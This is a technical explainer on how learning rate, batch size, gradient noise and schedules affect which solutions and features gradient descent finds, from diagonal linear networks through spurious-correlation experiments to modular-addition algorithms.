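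The choice affects how many examples are needed to generalise well. If only r of d inputs are relevant, the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm needs on the order of r log d examples, while the solution with the smallest sum of squares needs on the order of d.

### Finite steps shrink the scale

So far the step size has played no part. Now let gradient descent take finite steps, and write z for the learning rate times the gradient, z = ηg. For each input, one step gives

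u ← u − zv and v ← v − zu

Squaring both and subtracting shows what happens to the balance:

u² − v² ← (1 − z²)(u² − v²)

Gradient flow would have conserved it. A finite step shrinks it whenever |z| is between 0 and √2, whether z is positive or negative. Even and colleagues prove that a run which converges to a fit still minimises a hyperbolic entropy, up to a shift that they consider negligible, but with a smaller effective scale for each input:

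aᵢ = α² exp(−Qᵢ), where Qᵢ adds up q(z) = −log|1 − z²| over all steps

The paper calls Qᵢ the Gain. For small z, q(z) is about z² = η²g². A run at a tenth of the learning rate therefore accumulates only about a tenth of the Gain, even though it takes ten times as many steps to reach the same accumulated learning rate. The Gain disappears in the limit of gradient flow.

If the Gain is the same for all inputs, it works like a smaller α and makes the solution sparser. If it is uneven, the shape of the cost changes too. For small α,

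ψₐ(β) ≈ Σᵢ [ln(1/α) + ½Qᵢ] · |βᵢ|

so the inputs with the most Gain become the most expensive to use.

### The Drift

Sanyal and colleagues noticed that the shift can matter at large learning rates. Its effect depends on its size relative to the effective scale aᵢ, which the Gain may have made far smaller than α². The shift had seemed negligible to Even and colleagues because, for moderate steps, it never exceeds α², which is tiny next to the coefficients.

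The shift comes from a second error of finite steps. Each step multiplies u + v by 1 − z and u − v by 1 + z. With the same gradient, gradient flow would multiply them by e⁻ᶻ and eᶻ. The logarithm of the ratio (u + v)/(u − v), which together with the balance determines β, therefore falls by log|(1 + z)/(1 − z)| instead of 2z. The difference is what the researchers call the Drift of the step:

d(z) = log|(1 + z)/(1 − z)| − 2z

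Training ends at the fit that minimises ψₐ(β) + ½ Σᵢ Dᵢβᵢ, where Dᵢ is the total for input i. A negative Dᵢ reduces the penalty on a positive βᵢ.

Gain does not depend on the sign of the gradient, but Drift changes sign with it. An example is a step with z = 0.5 followed by one with z = −0.5.

| Step | Gain | Drift | Effective scale multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 0.5 | 0.288 | 0.099 | 0.75 |
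| z = −0.5 | 0.288 | −0.099 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.575 | 0 | 0.5625 |

Because of this difference, the Drift and the Gain behave differently in two phases of training. During progressive sharpening, the gradients can keep the same sign for many steps, and both quantities build up. Sanyal and colleagues prove that as long as the sign holds and |z| stays below 1, the accumulated Drift is at least ⅔Σ|z|³. Because of the cube, most of it comes from the first steps, when the gradients are largest. At the edge of stability, successive gradients nearly reverse, so the Drift stalls while the Gain continues to grow. Even and colleagues found that the Gain explodes as the step size approaches the largest one at which training still converges, because training oscillates for longer before the loss falls.

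### An example with three inputs

Sanyal and colleagues study the competition in a problem with two equations and three coefficients:

√2·β₁ + β₃ = B

√2·β₂ + β₃ = B

One solution is sparse, (0, 0, B), and another is dense, (B/√2, B/√2, 0). The sparse solution has the smaller ℓ1 norm, B compared with 1.41B. But its minimum sharpness, over all choices of u and v that produce it, is higher, at 2B compared with 1.41B for the dense solution.

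They trained the network with B = 3.1 at two learning rates. At η = 0.3, z at the first step is −0.93 for β₃ and −0.66 for each of the other two, which gives the following values.

| Coefficient | Gain | Drift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₃ | 2.00 | −1.46 | 0.54 |
| β₁ and β₂, each | 0.57 | −0.26 | 0.30 |

In the small-α approximation, the Gain of this one step adds 3.10 to the cost of the sparse solution and 1.24 to that of the dense one. Including the Drift reduces these additions to 0.84 and 0.67, which cancels about nine tenths of the advantage the Gain gives the dense solution.

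The remaining tenth arises because finite steps slow the growth of every coefficient but slow the fastest-growing one, β₃, the most, which gives the others time to catch up. While a coefficient is growing, gradient descent multiplies it by (1 + |z|)² in one step, whereas gradient flow at a constant gradient would multiply it by about e^(2|z|) over the same step. These factors are 3.72 and 6.42 for β₃, and 2.75 and 3.73 for the others.

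After 500 steps at η = 0.3, the network had stayed below the edge of stability and come close to the sparse solution. At η = 0.4 it oscillated, the Gain kept accumulating with little further Drift, and β₁ and β₂ ended up larger. This is consistent with the stability limit, which is 6.7 at η = 0.3 and 5 at η = 0.4, since the sparse solution has a sharpness of at least 6.2. At the higher rate, gradient descent can settle only at fits where β₃ is below about 1.05. Unlike with abx, rearranging the weights cannot avoid this restriction, so the step size rules out a function.

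Very large steps swap which solution each effect favours. With B = 16 and η = 0.1, all three values of |z| start above 1, so the Gain by itself favours the sparse solution and the Drift favours the dense one. Both effects reverse as the gradients shrink, but by the growth factors above, their sum favours the dense solution in this example for as long as the coefficients are growing.

A larger experiment, with 48 examples and 768 inputs, of which 4 were relevant, gave similar results. The researchers trained at η = 0.35 for 500 steps, then lowered η to 0.05. At each checkpoint, they calculated which solution the accumulated Gain and Drift would select. With both terms included, the calculation converged to the β that gradient descent reached, but without the Drift it gave a much denser solution. Gradient flow, which has neither term, reached the sparsest solution, so in this experiment the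 Drift only partly offset the loss of sparsity caused by large full-batch steps.

### When larger steps give sparser solutions

Even and colleagues trained diagonal networks on 20 examples, each with 30 random inputs, of which 3 were relevant, and measured the test loss after convergence. Larger step sizes lowered the test loss for SGD with one example per update but raised it for full-batch gradient descent.

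They explain this by how the gradients are distributed across the inputs at the start of training. Averaged over all examples, the gradient is large only for the relevant inputs, since the others have almost no correlation with the target. Full-batch training therefore accumulates most of its Gain on the relevant inputs. The gradient of a single example is noisy, and its average squared size is about the same for every input, so the Gain of SGD is nearly uniform and acts like a smaller initial scale. It is also larger overall, because the total grows with the learning rate divided by the batch size. The explanation is weakest in inferring the distribution of the Gain from the first few steps, which the researchers support with observations but do not prove.

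Full-batch training doesn't always lose sparsity. *Implicit Bias of the Step Size in Linear Diagonal Neural Networks* (2022) proves that when the inputs don't average to zero, a large step can bring the network into the rich, sparse regime even where gradient flow would stay in the lazy one. The proof uses dynamical stability to show that any minimum that is stable at a large step has a limited weighted ℓ1 norm, with one weight for each input. But *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* reports that the learning rate barely affected the test error of full-batch training in experiments with a large initial scale.

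Even in this model, therefore, a larger step can favour either sparse or dense solutions. It lowers the effective scale, which favours sparsity, but it does so most where gradients are large, which works against sparsity if those are the inputs that matter.

### Redistributing the Gain

If the uneven Gain is what spoils sparse recovery, changing its distribution should help. Sanyal and colleagues tested this with a modified update that they call Gain Control:

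u ← [(1 + z²)u − zv]/√M

v ← [(1 + z²)v − zu]/√M

Here M is the largest value of 1 + z² + z⁴ over all inputs. The Gain of a step becomes log M − log(1 + z² + z⁴), which is zero for the input with the largest gradient and positive for inputs with smaller gradients. In the first step of the three-input example at η = 0.3, β₃ would have a Gain of 0 instead of 2.00, and the other two would have 0.48 each. The method does not require knowing in advance which inputs are relevant.

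On the problem with 768 inputs, Gain Control came much closer to the true coefficients than either full-batch gradient descent or SGD with batches of 12. All three runs had reached the edge of stability. Gain Control kept this advantage when the learning rate fell gradually from 0.35 to 0.05, and also at a constant rate of 0.1, although it converged more slowly there. The proof of convergence covers only much smaller steps.

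This is better evidence than a correlation between Gain and density, because the researchers intervened on the supposed cause. But the new update also changes the Drift and rescales all the weights, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the Gain.

### What the model leaves out

Even in this model, the learning rate alone is not enough to calculate the final solution, because Gain and Drift depend on the gradients of the entire run. The formulas therefore explain a result after training but only partly predict it beforehand. They also assume that the run converges to a perfect fit.

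The role of the initial scale depends on several of the model's simplifications. According to *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021), a strong imbalance between the two layers can keep a network in the lazy regime even when its overall scale is very small. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) shows that if the squared loss is replaced with a loss used for classification, long enough training leads to the rich regime from any initial scale, so the scale partly determines how long the change takes.

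*Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) extends the analysis to any number of layers, for both full-batch gradient descent and SGD. Taking finite steps again has the same effect as changing the initialisation, and the change is at most proportional to the step size.

The model's most serious omission is feature learning. A real network combines inputs into new quantities, but in a diagonal network each pair of weights handles one input, and the output remains linear in the inputs. Sparsity here therefore only means ignoring some inputs. The formulas also don't apply to Adam, because it gives every weight its own step size.

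Real networks show a related trade-off. In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers with full batches at many learning rates, starting from the same weights and stopping at the same training loss. Up to a critical rate of about 2/s, where s is the highest sharpness along the gradient-flow path, the final sharpness and the size of the weights barely changed. Above it, sharpness fell and the ℓ1 norm of the weights rose. In the three-input example, the highest sharpness along the gradient-flow path to the sparse solution is about 6.2, which would put the critical rate near 2/6.2 = 0.32, between the two rates the researchers tried. The classifiers with the smallest norm never had the lowest test error, and in some settings an intermediate learning rate did best. But the norm of a network's weights is only a loose counterpart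 to the sparsity of β.

Sanyal and colleagues also looked for Gain and Drift in an image transformer, which they trained for 300 passes over ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They tracked the product of two weight matrices that controls which parts of an image the model relates to each other. The Drift built up early and levelled off while the Gain kept growing, as in the diagonal network. At a batch size of 128, doubling the learning rate from 0.02 to 0.04 lowered the effective rank of these products, a rough count of their independent directions, from 1,959 to 1,816. Accuracy fell from 79.7% to 79.2%. The researchers call the result only suggestive, because their measure ignores rotations of the matrices and because Muon, the training algorithm they used, doesn't update coordinates separately as gradient descent does.

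## Gradient noise, fast starts and which features are learned

In the diagonal network, gradient noise determined whether larger steps favoured sparse or dense solutions. A higher learning rate amplifies this noise, and several groups have argued that the noise also changes which features real networks learn, especially if the rate starts high and falls later.

### The ratio of learning rate to batch size

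If the gradients of single examples have variance s² for a given weight, each SGD step on a small batch of B examples adds a variance of η²s²/B to that weight. Over the τ/η steps it takes to reach an accumulated learning rate τ, this adds up to

(τ/η) · η²s²/B = τ · (η/B) · s²

At the same τ, the noise is therefore proportional to η/B. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves it unchanged.

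Smith, Kindermans and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size*, use the noise scale g = η(N/B − 1), where N is the number of training examples. It is about ηN/B for small batches and zero for full ones. (The term is ambiguous. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) uses "noise scale" for another quantity, which grows when the learning rate falls.)

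Smith and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. One schedule cut the learning rate by a factor of five at several points in training. Another kept the rate constant and made the batches five times larger at the same points, and a third combined the two methods. The three training curves were almost identical when plotted against the number of passes over the data, and the test accuracies were almost identical too. This also held for plain SGD and for Adam.

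The experiment supports the idea that η and B matter mainly through their ratio. It doesn't show that noise changes the solution, because all three schedules had the same noise scale throughout. They also made the same progress, since one pass over the data adds ηN/B to the accumulated learning rate.

### How noise puts pressure on features

*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2023) shows that for squared error, an SGD step on one example equals a full-batch step with randomly altered targets. The size of the alterations depends on the training loss, so the noise disappears once the network fits every example. The noise also moves the weights only in directions that change the network's output on the training examples. If it were equally strong in all directions and whatever the weights' current values, it might only make the weights jitter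 around the path they would take anyway.

In a diagonal network, the noise therefore multiplies the weights (strictly, the sum and the difference of each pair) by random factors instead of adding random amounts to them. Suppose each factor is 1.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. The average size of a weight stays the same, but a weight multiplied once by each factor shrinks to 0.91 of its former size. After 100 steps, a typical weight is less than 1% of its original size. The gradient restores the weights that the network needs to fit the data, and the others shrink towards zero.

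The pressure lasts only while the training loss is above zero, and a high learning rate can keep the loss there. The weights then bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss without reaching the floor. Andriushchenko and colleagues call this loss stabilisation, and prove that in a regression model with one weight, SGD keeps bouncing indefinitely at certain learning rates. In diagonal networks, the coefficients outside the sparsest solution shrink exponentially during this phase, while the others fluctuate around their correct values. Lowering the learning rate afterwards lets the network settle at the sparsest solution.

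The researchers only conjecture a similar effect for other networks. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, it would favour hidden units that respond to few training examples. They report sparser features in experiments on networks of increasing complexity. They also trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with different step sizes and schedules, and its test error ranged from 12% to 35%. A longer phase with a large step size gave better results even though the training loss made no progress during it, so the network must have changed in some way that the loss didn't reflect.

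### Why a fast start can change what the network learns

*Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (Li, Wei and Ma, 2019) introduced the idea that the initial learning rate affects a network's features by changing the order in which it learns them. Li, Wei and Ma wanted to explain a puzzling result on CIFAR-10. A network that started at a learning rate of 0.01 did better on both training and validation images than one that started at 0.1, until the 60th pass over the data, when the rate was scheduled to drop. After the drop, the network that had started at 0.1 overtook the other.

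To explain this, they constructed data with two kinds of pattern. The noisy pattern is linear, so a very simple classifier can fit it, but it has so many dimensions that learning it accurately takes many examples. The clean pattern consists of three nearly identical vectors, and the middle one has a different label from the outer two. No linear classifier can separate them, but a neural network can memorise them from few examples. In the simplified version of the argument, 20% of the training examples contain only the noisy pattern, 20% only the clean one and 60% both.

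With a low learning rate, the network quickly learns the clean pattern. It then correctly classifies the mixed examples, which make up 60% of the data, so their gradients become tiny and do almost nothing to help it learn the noisy pattern. It has to learn the noisy pattern from the 20% of examples that contain only that pattern, which is too few.

With a high learning rate, the network cannot learn the clean pattern at first. To separate such similar vectors, particular ReLU units must switch on for some of them and off for others, but the noise keeps changing which units are on. The network still learns the noisy pattern from 80% of the examples, because one linear solution works whichever units are on. When the learning rate falls, the units stop switching at random, and the network learns the clean pattern without forgetting the noisy one.

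Li and colleagues prove this for a two-layer network. Let N be the number of examples, d the dimension of each pattern, and p the share of examples with only the noisy pattern. Ignoring logarithms, the test error is at least of order p for the slow start but only about p√(d/N) for the fast start. The slow run trains to a loss at least as low as the fast run's, so its higher test error isn't due to unfinished training. The advantage may be small in absolute terms, because the theorem sets p to d/(2N), which is only 0.5% with 100 examples per dimension. The proof adds artificial Gaussian noise to the gradients instead of analysing minibatches.

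In the image experiment, the researchers added a 7 × 7 pixel patch to CIFAR-10 as the easily memorised pattern. About 64% of the training images contained both a photograph and a patch, 20% only a photograph and 16% only a patch. A network trained at a low learning rate learned the patch very quickly, while one that started at a high rate did not learn it until the rate fell. The low-rate network correctly classified 70% of photographs without a patch, compared with about 83% for the same kind of network trained at a low rate on unmodified CIFAR-10.

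A further run kept the low learning rate but added random noise before each ReLU layer. It too learned the patch only after the researchers reduced the noise. On ordinary CIFAR-10, this method raised the accuracy of low-rate training by 4.72%. This is the paper's most direct evidence that noise causes the effect, because the learning rate stayed low.

In 2020, Jastrzebski and colleagues proposed another reason why the start of training matters. Their break-even point is the moment early in training when the curvature and gradient noise have grown until SGD is only just stable at its learning rate and batch size. With a higher learning rate, training reaches this point sooner and at a lower curvature. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, summarise the result as showing that high early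 rates keep the weights out of narrow valleys. The break-even analysis in effect applies the noisy stability condition to the path of training as well as its end point, but it is not enough to establish which features the network learns.

### Learning rates and shortcuts

Barsbey and colleagues studied features more directly, using data with a spurious correlation. This is a shortcut that predicts the label in most training examples but not in the test set, like the grass behind the cows. They used four groups of data sets:

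- In two synthetic sets, the shortcut was the parity of a short string of bits (the label was the parity of a longer one) or the position of a shape in the image.
- Four sets combined or altered standard images. In Colored MNIST, for example, the label is the shape of a handwritten digit and the shortcut is its colour. The others were Double MNIST (two digits, with the brighter one as the shortcut), MNIST-CIFAR (a digit next to a photograph) and Corrupted CIFAR-10 (a type of image distortion).
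- Two sets of real photographs were CelebA, with hair colour as the shortcut for gender, and Waterbirds, with the background as the shortcut for the kind of bird.
- CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet had no shortcut that the researchers had chosen in advance.

In most of the synthetic and altered sets, between 2.5% and 10% of the training images conflicted with the shortcut. Except in the experiments with a pretrained transformer, the networks trained at a constant learning rate, mostly with SGD, until they classified every training example correctly. The table gives the lowest and highest values across the learning rates for some of the runs. Prunability is the average share of its accuracy that a network keeps after the researchers remove 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its units.

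| Data | Network | Learning rates | Test accuracy (%) | Prunability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Fully connected | 0.01 to 0.75 | 55.3 to 85.7 | 0.56 to 0.78 |
| Colored MNIST | Fully connected | 0.001 to 0.5 | 72.7 to 76.1 | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68.3 to 91.5 | 0.25 to 0.77 |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 55.7 to 86.4 | 0.28 to 0.49 |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 85.4 to 95.6 | 0.29 to 0.71 |
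| MNIST-CIFAR | Fully connected | 0.001 to 0.01 | 35.2 to 35.4 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 26.2 to 47.5 | 0.31 to 0.74 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.001 to 0.5 | 35.2 to 47.8 | 0.27 to 0.80 |
| CelebA | Swin Transformer | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴ | 40.9 to 48.2 | 0.34 to 0.61 |

Both measures generally rose with the learning rate. The effect was large in the residual networks (ResNets) and small or absent in the fully connected networks trained on images. The CelebA accuracy is for the worst-classified group. The other test sets have no correlation between shortcut and label, so with ten equally common classes, about nine in ten test images conflict with the shortcut. Barsbey and colleagues don't report accuracy on the conflicting images alone, but if ResNet-18 classified all the other Colored MNIST images correctly, its accuracy on the conflicting ones would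 have ranged from about 65% to 91%.

Unfinished training is an unlikely explanation, since the runs had all fitted their training data. Training them further, until the loss was below 10⁻⁵, hardly changed the test accuracy at either low or high learning rates. On CIFAR-10, most of the benefit of a high learning rate came from the start of training. A network whose rate fell from 0.1 to 0.001 within the first 1,000 steps did almost as well as one that stayed at 0.1.

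### How conflicting examples come to dominate the gradient

According to Barsbey and colleagues, networks learn the simple shortcut first at any learning rate. A high rate then makes the weights grow quickly, which increases the network's class scores. This makes its predictions more confident, including incorrect predictions on examples that conflict with the shortcut.

Cross-entropy loss is very high for confident mistakes. Suppose there are two classes, the predicted class scores k higher than the other, and the shortcut is wrong on one example in 40. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵏ) on a correctly classified example and log(1 + eᵏ) on a misclassified one.

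| Score difference k | Loss if correct | Loss if wrong | Share of total loss from the conflicting example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 5.007 | 95% |

The ratio of the two losses grows roughly like keᵏ as k increases. When k is large, the few conflicting examples account for most of the gradient, which pushes the network away from the shortcut. At a low learning rate this push is weaker, so the network can keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions.

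The researchers found that test accuracy was strongly correlated with the largest share of the loss that conflicting examples reached during training. The learning rate changes both, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. Somewhat better evidence comes from focal loss, which is designed to give more weight to badly predicted examples. On Colored MNIST, ResNet-18 reached 91.8% with the best focal loss setting, compared with 92.2% at the best learning rate in the same set of experiments. But on MNIST-CIFAR, focal loss reached only 40.4%, compared with 47.5%.

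Changing the batch size moved accuracy on Colored MNIST between 68.4% and 90.3%, almost as much as changing the learning rate did. That fits an explanation based on η/B, the ratio of learning rate to batch size. But the proposed mechanism only requires weights to grow fast enough for the network to become confident in the shortcut before it has memorised the exceptions. This could also happen with full batches, where there is no gradient noise.

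Barsbey and colleagues also propose a different mechanism from Li and colleagues. In Li and colleagues' data, the shortcut is a fine detail that noise prevents the network from learning until the learning rate falls. For Barsbey and colleagues, the shortcut is the easiest feature to learn, and a high learning rate makes the network stop relying on it. Both effects could occur, but for different shortcuts. A high learning rate therefore may not protect against every misleading feature, particularly one that is easy to learn and has no exceptions in the training data.

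The results also count against the idea that sparse features explain why networks trained at high learning rates generalise well. Accuracy and prunability began to improve at lower learning rates than sparsity did. Barsbey and colleagues conclude that the sparsity is a consequence of high learning rates and not the reason for the better accuracy.

### Whether noise is necessary

Geiping and colleagues showed in 2021 that a network doesn't need minibatch noise to generalise well. They trained an image classifier on full batches, with explicit regularisation, and it reached an accuracy similar to that of one trained with SGD.

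This refutes the claim that gradient noise is necessary, but noise may still affect which solution a network learns when it is present. The explicit regularisation may influence training in the same way as the noise it replaces, just as Li and colleagues could replace a high learning rate with noise inside the network. Two networks with similar accuracy may also use different features. The regularisation seems to matter, since Andriushchenko and colleagues cite work in which full-batch training with large steps alone led to flat solutions that generalised poorly.

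Speed also affects full-batch training, since the catapult effect can occur without gradient noise. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) analyses a simple network in which the switch from a steadily falling loss to a catapult becomes perfectly sharp in a suitable limit of very wide networks, like a phase transition in physics. A fast start can thus influence the solution through both noise and step size, which many minibatch experiments don't separate.

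### The comparison with cooling a material

When a metal or magnet cools, its particles settle into an ordered arrangement, and faster cooling leaves more defects. Simulated annealing applies this idea to optimisation problems by making random changes whose size depends on an artificial temperature, which it gradually lowers. Tanaka and Tamura (2012), in *Quantum Annealing*, note that sufficiently slow cooling guarantees the best solution.

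Smith and colleagues treat the noise scale as a temperature and describe learning-rate decay as simulated annealing. On this view, a high initial learning rate is a hot start, and faster decay is faster cooling. A run with a low rate throughout starts cold, which resembles a sudden quench more than slow cooling. The advantage of a high initial rate in Li and colleagues' experiments fits this part of the analogy.

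The Kibble-Zurek argument predicts how the number of defects depends on cooling speed. Consider a magnet near the critical temperature at which order appears, and let ε be its relative distance from that temperature. *Annealing Dynamics of Regular Rotor Networks* (2024) gives the two relations that the argument needs, here with simpler symbols:

relaxation time = R₀/εᵃ and size of ordered regions = ξ₀/εᵇ

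The relaxation time is how long the magnet takes to adjust to a new temperature. It grows without limit as ε approaches zero. If cooling takes a total time Q, then ε = t/Q when a time t remains before the transition. As *Noise-augmented Chaotic Ising Machines for Combinatorial Optimization and Sampling* (2024) explains, the magnet can no longer keep up once the remaining time equals the relaxation time:

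t = R₀(Q/t)ᵃ, so t = R₀^(1/(1+a)) · Q^(a/(1+a))

At that moment ε is (R₀/Q)^(1/(1+a)), and the ordered regions have a size proportional to Q^(b/(1+a)). The direction of order in each region is independent of the others, and defects form where the directions don't match. For point defects in a plane, the number per unit area is proportional to Q^(−2b/(1+a)). With the textbook values a = 1 and b = ½, this is proportional to 1/√Q, so cooling a hundred times more slowly leaves a tenth as many defects.

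The argument is incomplete even in physics. *Kibble-Zurek mechanism and infinitely slow annealing through critical points* (2010) shows that the ordered regions keep growing afterwards, which removes many more defects.

### Where the comparison fails

The noise in SGD depends on the weights, affects some directions much more than others and can vanish when the network fits its data. In simulated annealing, the temperature doesn't depend on the current state. The guarantee that sufficiently slow cooling finds a global minimum therefore doesn't carry over to SGD. The learning rate η also sets the stability limit 2/η, which has no counterpart in simulated annealing.

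Annealing also has a different goal from training. It is meant to reach the state with the lowest energy, and defects raise the energy. In a large network, many solutions have zero training loss, so the network can rely on the wrong feature without raising the loss. Smith and colleagues speculate that slow cooling could even be a disadvantage. It would help the network find the global minimum, which may be sharp, while lowering the learning rate in sudden steps could trap it in a flatter minimum with a higher loss.

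Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues (2026), in *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?*, searched thousands of schedules for a small image classifier and hundreds for a small language model. The best ones had a warmup and a gradual decay, but the overall size of the learning rate mattered far more than the shape of the schedule. The study measured training loss in short runs, so it doesn't show whether slower decay leads to different features.

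The Kibble-Zurek argument also depends on a critical point at which the relaxation time diverges. *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks* (2024) reports a similar divergence in networks trained on Bach chorales, where the time needed to reach a low loss appeared to grow like 1/(w − w_c) as the network's width w approached a critical value w_c. But the researchers varied the width, not the speed of cooling, and a learning-rate schedule doesn't necessarily pass through such a point.

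No one seems to have measured a Kibble-Zurek law for learning-rate decay. *Machine learning topological defect formation* (2025) reports a network whose validation loss follows Kibble-Zurek scaling, but the network predicts defects in a simulated material, and the cooling time is that of the material. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) applies thermodynamics to training itself, but it describes the state that SGD settles into at different constant learning rates and leaves the changes during training to future work. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) proposes a rate law based on a different mechanism, nucleation, the process by which crystals begin to form. To test the Kibble-Zurek law in a network, researchers would first have to define a defect in its features, then count defects at the same training loss while changing only how long the decay lasts.

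## Competition between solutions that are learned at different speeds

Some parts of a network learn faster than others even under gradient flow, where the overall learning rate cannot change the path. If two parts have separate jobs, the slower one just finishes later, but if both can do the same job, the faster one may leave the slower one with nothing to learn.

### Modes learned one after another

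*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), analysed a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by two or more weight matrices with no nonlinear step between them. Such a network can only compute linear functions, but its training is nonlinear because the gradient for each layer depends on the weights of the others. They split the relation between inputs and outputs into modes, independent components that each link one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs. The strength s of a mode measures how strongly its two patterns are correlated in the training data.

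With two weight matrices, uncorrelated inputs and suitably aligned starting weights, the modes do not affect each other. Each one then behaves like the small network abx, with a weight a into the hidden layer and a weight b out of it:

T·da/dt = b(s − ab) and T·db/dt = a(s − ab)

Here t counts training steps and T = 1/η, where η is the learning rate. The difference a² − b² stays constant, like the balance in the diagonal network. If a and b start equal, their product u = ab obeys

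T·du/dt = 2u(s − u)

so u first grows exponentially at the rate 2s/T and then levels off at s. Solving the equation gives the time to get from u₀ to u:

t = (T/2s) · ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

Starting from u₀ = 0.001, a mode with s = 3 takes about 1.7T to reach 90% of its final value, and a mode with s = 1 takes about 4.6T. The learning rate affects only T, so changing it rescales both times by the same factor. After 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, the mode with s = 3 is 98% learned and the mode with s = 1 is only 5% learned. As in the earlier example with a fast and a slow weight, more training would close the gap, so the only choice here is when to stop training.

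Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations that started from small random weights, in which the modes do interact. The formula approximated the learning curves reasonably well for a linear network and for one with a nonlinear hidden layer, although they expect the second result to depend on the task. The interaction pushes the modes apart until each uses its own direction in the hidden layer.

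If the hidden layer has fewer units than there are modes, the network can't learn them all. With N hidden units, the only stable outcome is for the network to represent the N strongest modes. These are also the modes it learns fastest, but they remain because keeping them gives the lowest loss and every other combination is unstable, not because of their speed.

Weinmann and Klopotek (2026), in *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders*, found a similar sequence in nonlinear networks, and they did vary the learning rate. They trained autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it, on states of the Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins that each point up or down. The networks first learned the magnetisation (the sum of all spins) and later the energy, which depends on how many neighbouring spins agree. The learning rates were 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, and the experiments also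 varied depth, width and batch size. At the two higher rates, deep networks stalled before learning either quantity. The mode equations do not predict this, because in them a higher rate only makes everything happen sooner. But a stalled network has not fitted its data, so the stall is a failure to reach a solution rather than a switch from one solution to another.

### Two pathways to the same output

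The following worked illustration changes one thing in the mode equation. Two pathways now contribute u₁ and u₂ to the same mode, and each has its own speed cᵢ. With time in units of T,

duᵢ/dt = 2cᵢuᵢ(s − u₁ − u₂)

Both pathways respond to the same remaining error, s − u₁ − u₂. Dividing by cᵢuᵢ gives

(1/cᵢ) · d(ln uᵢ)/dt = 2(s − u₁ − u₂)

The right-hand side is the same for both pathways, so the difference between (ln u₁)/c₁ and (ln u₂)/c₂ never changes. In other words, training conserves

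u₁^(1/c₁) / u₂^(1/c₂)

Training ends when u₁ + u₂ = s, and the two conditions together determine how much each pathway contributes. For s = 1 they give these values:

| Speed ratio c₁/c₂ | Start of u₁ | Start of u₂ | Final u₁ | Final u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
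| 2 | 0.001 | 0.0224 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A pathway that is twice as fast as the other ends with 97% of the output because growth is exponential. While the faster pathway grows 1000-fold, the slower one grows only about 32-fold (√1000). In the plain regression model with two weights, where growth is not exponential, doubling one weight's speed would give it only two thirds of the output. The advantage shrinks if both pathways start larger, and the slower pathway can make up for its lower speed by starting about 22 times larger.

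The slower pathway never catches up, unlike the weak mode in the deep linear network, because neither pathway changes once the error is zero. If one pathway recognises cows by their shape and the other by the grass, their final shares determine how the network classifies a cow on a beach.

The overall learning rate again makes no difference under gradient flow, but finite steps change the result a little. If each weight in pathway i grows by a factor of 1 + ηcᵢ(1 − u₁ − u₂) per step, with c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 1, a learning rate of 0.4 lowers the faster pathway's share from 97% to 95%. As in the diagonal network, large steps slow the fastest growth the most. Anything that changes the ratio of the pathways' speeds, such as using separate learning rates for different layers, has a larger effect.

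### The clock and the pizza

Real networks can also solve one task in several ways. Modular addition means computing the remainder of a + b after division by some number p, as when a clock shows 1 o'clock three hours after 10. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on this task with p = 59 and found two main algorithms.

Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle, with number t at the angle wt, where w is a multiple of 2π/59. The clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles. This requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points. The score of each possible answer c is then

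cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest for the correct answer. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points instead. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to find the right line, or pizza slice. Absolute values are enough for this, and ReLU units can compute them easily. The scores become

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

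The extra factor is close to zero when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different spacings. One pizza network was right on 32.8% of pairs when restricted to one of its circles, and on 91.4% when restricted to three.

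Researchers can tell the algorithms apart by how the scores depend on a − b. In a network with constant attention, which gives every input position the same weight, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in each circle's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. A comparable network with ordinary attention used the clock.

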